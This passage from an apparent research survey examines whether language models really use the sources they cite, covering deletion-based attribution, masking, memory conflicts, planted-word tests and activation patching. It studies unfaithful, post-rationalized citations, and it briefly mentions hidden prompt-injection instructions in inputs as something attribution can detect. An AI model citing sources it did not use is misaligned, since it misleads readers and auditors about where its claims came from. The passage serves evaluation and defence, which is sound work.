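Suppose the hospital statement also explains that smoke contains carbon monoxide, and the fire report repeats this and cites the hospital. The citation is correct, but almost any language model learned that fact in training, so the citation could be post-rationalized and therefore unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues think that a model that answers from memory should cite its own memory or give no citation.

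To test whether a model used the source it names, researchers change the documents and see what happens to the output, or examine the model's internal computation. Comparing the report with the documents can't show whether the model used that source.

### Who needs to know about use

Someone checking a fact mostly needs a source that supports it. If the hospital statement says that smoke contains carbon monoxide, it is evidence for the model's sentence wherever the model got the claim. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) argue in *Cited but Unused* that a passage cannot confirm a claim the model did not take from it. That is hard to accept, because a birth certificate confirms a date of birth even if the clerk who typed the date already knew it.

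A better reason for readers to care is that a model which starts from an answer and looks for a matching passage may skip one that disagrees, such as the police statement that nine people went to hospital. Wallat and colleagues add that readers can judge support badly when legal and medical documents are complex, and would benefit from knowing that the model really worked from the text. But a model can use a source and still misreport it. The model almost certainly used C2 to write t3, which still presents a resident's remark as fact.

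An auditor has to predict how a system will behave on other documents, and so needs to know whether it used the source it cites. Suppose two systems give the same dose for a drug and correctly cite the same hospital guideline, but one took the dose from the guideline and the other from its training data. If the hospital then lowers the dose in the guideline, the first system will probably give the new dose, while the second may still give the old one. An auditor also has to find text that influences the output without supporting it, such as an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

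These needs differ, so an evaluation should report on each one separately. *ProvenAI* (2026) does this with three scores: whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

### Deleting sources at random

The obvious test is to delete a source and see whether the model still writes the sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sources at once:

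1. Split the input into sources, normally sentences.
2. Keep or delete each source at random, with equal probability.
3. Compute the probability $p$ that the model gives to the sentence it originally wrote, using only the remaining sources.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which sources were present.

With $v_i = 1$ if source $i$ was present and 0 if it was deleted, the linear model is

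$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the contribution of source $i$. The left side replaces $p$ because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a linear model can predict any number. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This works well because a sentence usually depends on only a few sources, and it reduces the number of deletions needed. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

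Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on questions about Wikipedia articles and on news summaries, using Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the sources with the highest weights and measured how far the probability of the sentence fell. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative they compared, including deleting one source at a time, which takes a separate run for every source. When they hid malicious instructions in the input, ContextCite ranked the instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. An entailment model may not flag such instructions, because they can influence the output without supporting anything it says.

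The fire report shows what the weights can hide. Suppose the model gives "Seven people went to hospital" a probability of 0.20 if it has B1 or C1, and 0.002 if it has neither. Suppose it gives t1 a probability of 0.20 if it has both A1 and A2, and 0.002 otherwise:

| Deleted | "Seven people went to hospital" (B1, C1) | t1 (A1, A2) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only the first source | 0.20 | 0.002 |
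| Only the second source | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Both sources | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Deleting one source at a time gives B1 and C1 a contribution of zero. Random deletion does better, because it removes both of them in about a quarter of the runs. On the scale of the linear model, the probabilities 0.20 and 0.002 are −1.39 and −6.21. If all four rows occur equally often, the weight of B1 is the average with B1 present minus the average with B1 deleted:

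$$w_{B1} = -1.39 - \frac{-1.39 - 6.21}{2} = 2.41$$

By symmetry, C1 also gets 2.41. (LASSO's penalty would make both weights slightly smaller.) For t1, the same calculation gives

$$w_{A1} = \frac{-1.39 - 6.21}{2} - (-6.21) = 2.41$$

All four weights are the same, although t1 needs both of its sources and the other sentence needs only one. An auditor has to look at the probabilities as well as the weights to distinguish these cases.

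Random deletion also stops working when a fact has many copies. If ten newspapers repeat the number seven, all ten disappear together in about one run in 1,024. The chance of this happening at least once in 32 runs is about 3%, so the method would probably show that none of the ten matters. The report itself can also act as a copy, because ContextCite keeps everything the model wrote before the sentence being tested. If a headline already says that seven people went to hospital, the model can take the number from there.

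### Masking a fact that appears in several places

Yuan and colleagues measured how much copies matter on pages from long documents. They gave models six pages containing a fact, at least one copy of it and some irrelevant material, and asked a question that needed the fact. For questions the model answered correctly, they covered the marked source and asked again, then covered every known copy and asked once more:

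| Model | Questions | Still correct with the marked source covered | Still correct with all copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Depending on the model, 41–56% of the correct answers survived the first mask but not the second. Covering a random area of the same size changed only 4–10% of answers, so damage to the page can't explain the result. The samples are small, but the effect is large in all four models. The true share may be higher, since some answers survived only because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

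Masking one passage therefore tests whether that passage is necessary, and masking every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact being in the input. Neither test can show which copy the model used. Suppose it used B1 and ignored C1. If B1 is masked, the model can still get "seven" from C1. Masking C1 changes nothing, and masking both removes the number from the answer. The results would be the same if the model had used C1 and ignored B1.

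Changing the copies could reveal more than masking them. If the number were eight in B1 and nine in C1, the number in the report would show which copy the model used. But the documents would then disagree, which might change how the model chooses between them.

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on these pages with the text-only model. When a copy was present, the marked source scored about a third as much as a source without copies, while all the copies together scored about as much as that single source. The credit was split in the same way as in the example with B1 and C1.

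An auditor can reduce the problem by searching for copies of a fact before masking anything. Yuan and colleagues had a model look for passages that state the same fact, then masked them together. Masking these passages had 78% of the effect of masking every copy that Claude had annotated for the study. But the search found only 55% of the pages with copies, and any copy it misses can still supply the answer.

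### Memory as another copy

When a model has learned a fact in training, it has another copy of that fact that editing the input can't mask. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested how this affects ContextCite and three other methods by comparing each method's ranking of the input passages before and after they trained the model on the facts in question. They measured agreement between the two rankings with a score that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. For Llama 3 8B, the four methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43.

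Trinh and colleagues conclude that the scores are unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even when the model already knows the fact. Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is used for. If the model would have written the same sentence without the passage, a score near zero correctly shows an auditor that the passage wasn't needed. But it is wrong as a measure of support, and a system that discarded low-scoring passages would discard evidence its readers need. An auditor also can't tell from a low score alone whether the passage was irrelevant or stated a fact the model already knew. Trinh and colleagues adapted the methods to separate these cases, but the adapted methods failed to do so.

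### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues added text to passages instead of deleting it. They asked Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to write answers with citations, to answer questions using five Wikipedia passages. They then took a few words from an answer that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to a different passage, and asked the question again. If the model now cites that passage, it may be choosing citations by matching words.

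The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random. The rate was 57% when retrieval had found the passage but the model had not originally cited it, and 55% when the model had originally cited it for something else. These rates cover only the 63–70% of cases in which the original words reappeared in the new answer.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a control. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

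The control measures how often the model would cite the altered passage without the planted words. If the model had not originally cited the passage for that claim, removing the words restores the original input. The model always chose its most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, and the control rate is zero. The control matters much more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation to the passage counts, the rate is 79–90% with the planted words and 100% without them, because the test selected passages that the model had cited. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% may have the same problem if they counted citations for other statements.

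The control doesn't explain the drop from 57% to at most 15% for uncited passages, since the control rate there is zero. The two tests used different models and counted different cases. Khan and Bhuyan also allowed only one citation per sentence, so a planted passage had to replace the original source instead of being listed beside it.

They also tested three search agents, all trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. The table shows how often the citation moved to the passage with the planted words:

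| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The training did not reduce the problem. Most of the differences could be due to chance, and the clearest change was a worsening of 3.0 percentage points for R-Search on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so a small improvement remains possible. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they had been trained to search. Still, the result is unsurprising, because an agent lost no reward for giving the right answer with the wrong citation. SelfCite's reward does depend on the citation.

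### What a moved citation means

One objection to this test, which Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, is that a passage with the planted words really does contain part of the claim. How serious this is depends on the sentence. Their rule plants the four consecutive words with the most letters. For "Seven people went to hospital", it would add "people went to hospital" to the fire log. Without the number, the log still wouldn't support the claim, so citing it instead of the hospital statement would be a mistake. But t3 has only four words, so the rule would add all of it, "The exits were locked", and a model that then cited the log would be doing nothing wrong.

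Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often each situation occurs, so their rates probably include some reasonable citations. The objection doesn't explain the Heath Ledger case, where the model switched its citation from a passage that fully supported its sentence to one that named the actor but not the film.

A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model could have read the answer in the passage about Ledger and then cited the cartoon. Planting tests how the model chooses a citation, but an auditor also wants to know where the answer came from. A citation that doesn't move may still be unfaithful, because a model can answer from memory and then cite the best available passage every time.

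Both studies used five passages of about 100 tokens, far less text than a contract or a patient's record. Khan and Bhuyan tested only 7-billion-parameter models with one prompt, and always put the planted words at the end of the passage. The difference between the Wikipedia and web questions suggests that the rate depends heavily on the material, so 14% shouldn't be quoted as a property of the model. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the test to training and penalizing a model when its citation follows the planted words. But if the planted words always came last, a model might learn only to give less weight to the ends of passages.

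### Changing the fact

Abbas and colleagues test more directly whether an answer came from memory. They find a value, such as a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages. They replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and ask again. A model that gives the false value followed the documents, and a model that repeats the original value relied on memory:

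| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models added citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the documents, so a reader can't use the presence of a citation to tell which claims came from the documents.

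These rates depend on how far the new value is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% with dates moved by 2–5 years and 16.3% with dates moved by 120–200 years. It may be reasonable for a model to discount a document that puts a modern event in the wrong century. In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value, added the one it had learned in training, and wrote that the source seemed wrong. Such warnings are useful to readers, but they make the test less representative of ordinary use, and stronger models may detect the changes more often.

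The test also shows only which source the model follows when its memory and the documents disagree. In the original input they agree, so the model may have used either or both. A low rate therefore doesn't prove that the other answers came from the documents.

Abbas and colleagues then looked for a way to identify claims from memory without asking the model again. They measured each method with AUROC, the chance that it correctly ranks a random claim from memory against a random claim from the documents, where guessing scores 0.5. Deleting one passage at a time scored 0.54–0.67. The best method compared the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without the documents, and averaged 0.79. This was still not accurate enough to act on, because it measures whether the model could have produced the claim without the documents, rather than whether it used them.

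Entailment models did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues blame the task, since a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This is a good explanation for ordinary documents, but not for their test, in which they had replaced the value in every passage. A claim from memory therefore contradicted the passage it cited, and a competent checker should have detected that. Their result shows that these entailment models miss a changed date, but not how well a stronger judge would do.

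### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the computation that leads Llama 3.1 8B to add a citation. They asked simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a sentence that gives the answer and once with an unrelated sentence of similar structure. After the model's answer, they compared its preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, with its preference for a full stop.

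They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If copying the values of one component changes the preference, that component affects the decision to cite. The result is the share of the original difference that the copied values restore:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{unrelated}}{\text{relevant} - \text{unrelated}}$$

Here "relevant" and "unrelated" are the preferences for a citation in the two runs, and "patched" is the preference in the unrelated run after the change.

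An early part of the network seems to mark "Uganda" in the document and pass the mark to the same word in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, changing the values at that word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that the model cites largely by matching names, through a process that may be separate from the one that produces the answer.

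They tested the citing process by strengthening or weakening the components they had identified. Strengthening these components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with little effect on the answers. Weakening the ones needed for citing by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On questions that need several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, so it helps but is far from a solution.

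The separation between citing and answering is less certain because van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produces the answer. Their unrelated sentences also differ in both the name and the answer, which limits what they can say about name matching. A sentence about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would test whether the name alone is enough. If it is, that could help explain the Heath Ledger case, where the planted words added the actor's name to a passage about the Joker. This connection is only a guess, because that case involved a different model.

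Other methods identify sources from attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next one. A model computes these weights in many parallel units called heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that average attention identified the sources a model used nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama 3 8B, but quite poorly for Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learns how much to count each head by predicting what happens when sources are deleted. It performs about as well as earlier methods with much less computation. Because it learns from deletions, it should have the same trouble with copies.

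*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) uses selected attention heads to find evidence in long documents with text and images. To select them, the researchers replaced the evidence for 90 questions with material from other documents and picked the heads whose attention to that place fell the most. On 608 other questions, these heads found the marked evidence better than the same model did when asked for citations, with an F1 of 60 against 49 for text and 78 against 62 for images. They also took about two seconds, compared with 16 when the model was asked for citations.

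This intervention shows that the heads respond to the evidence, but the final scores only measure whether a passage supports the answer. The answers came with the dataset, so the model was finding sources for text it hadn't written. To test whether the model uses a passage, the researchers would have to let it write its own answer, remove the passage its attention points to, and see whether the answer changes.
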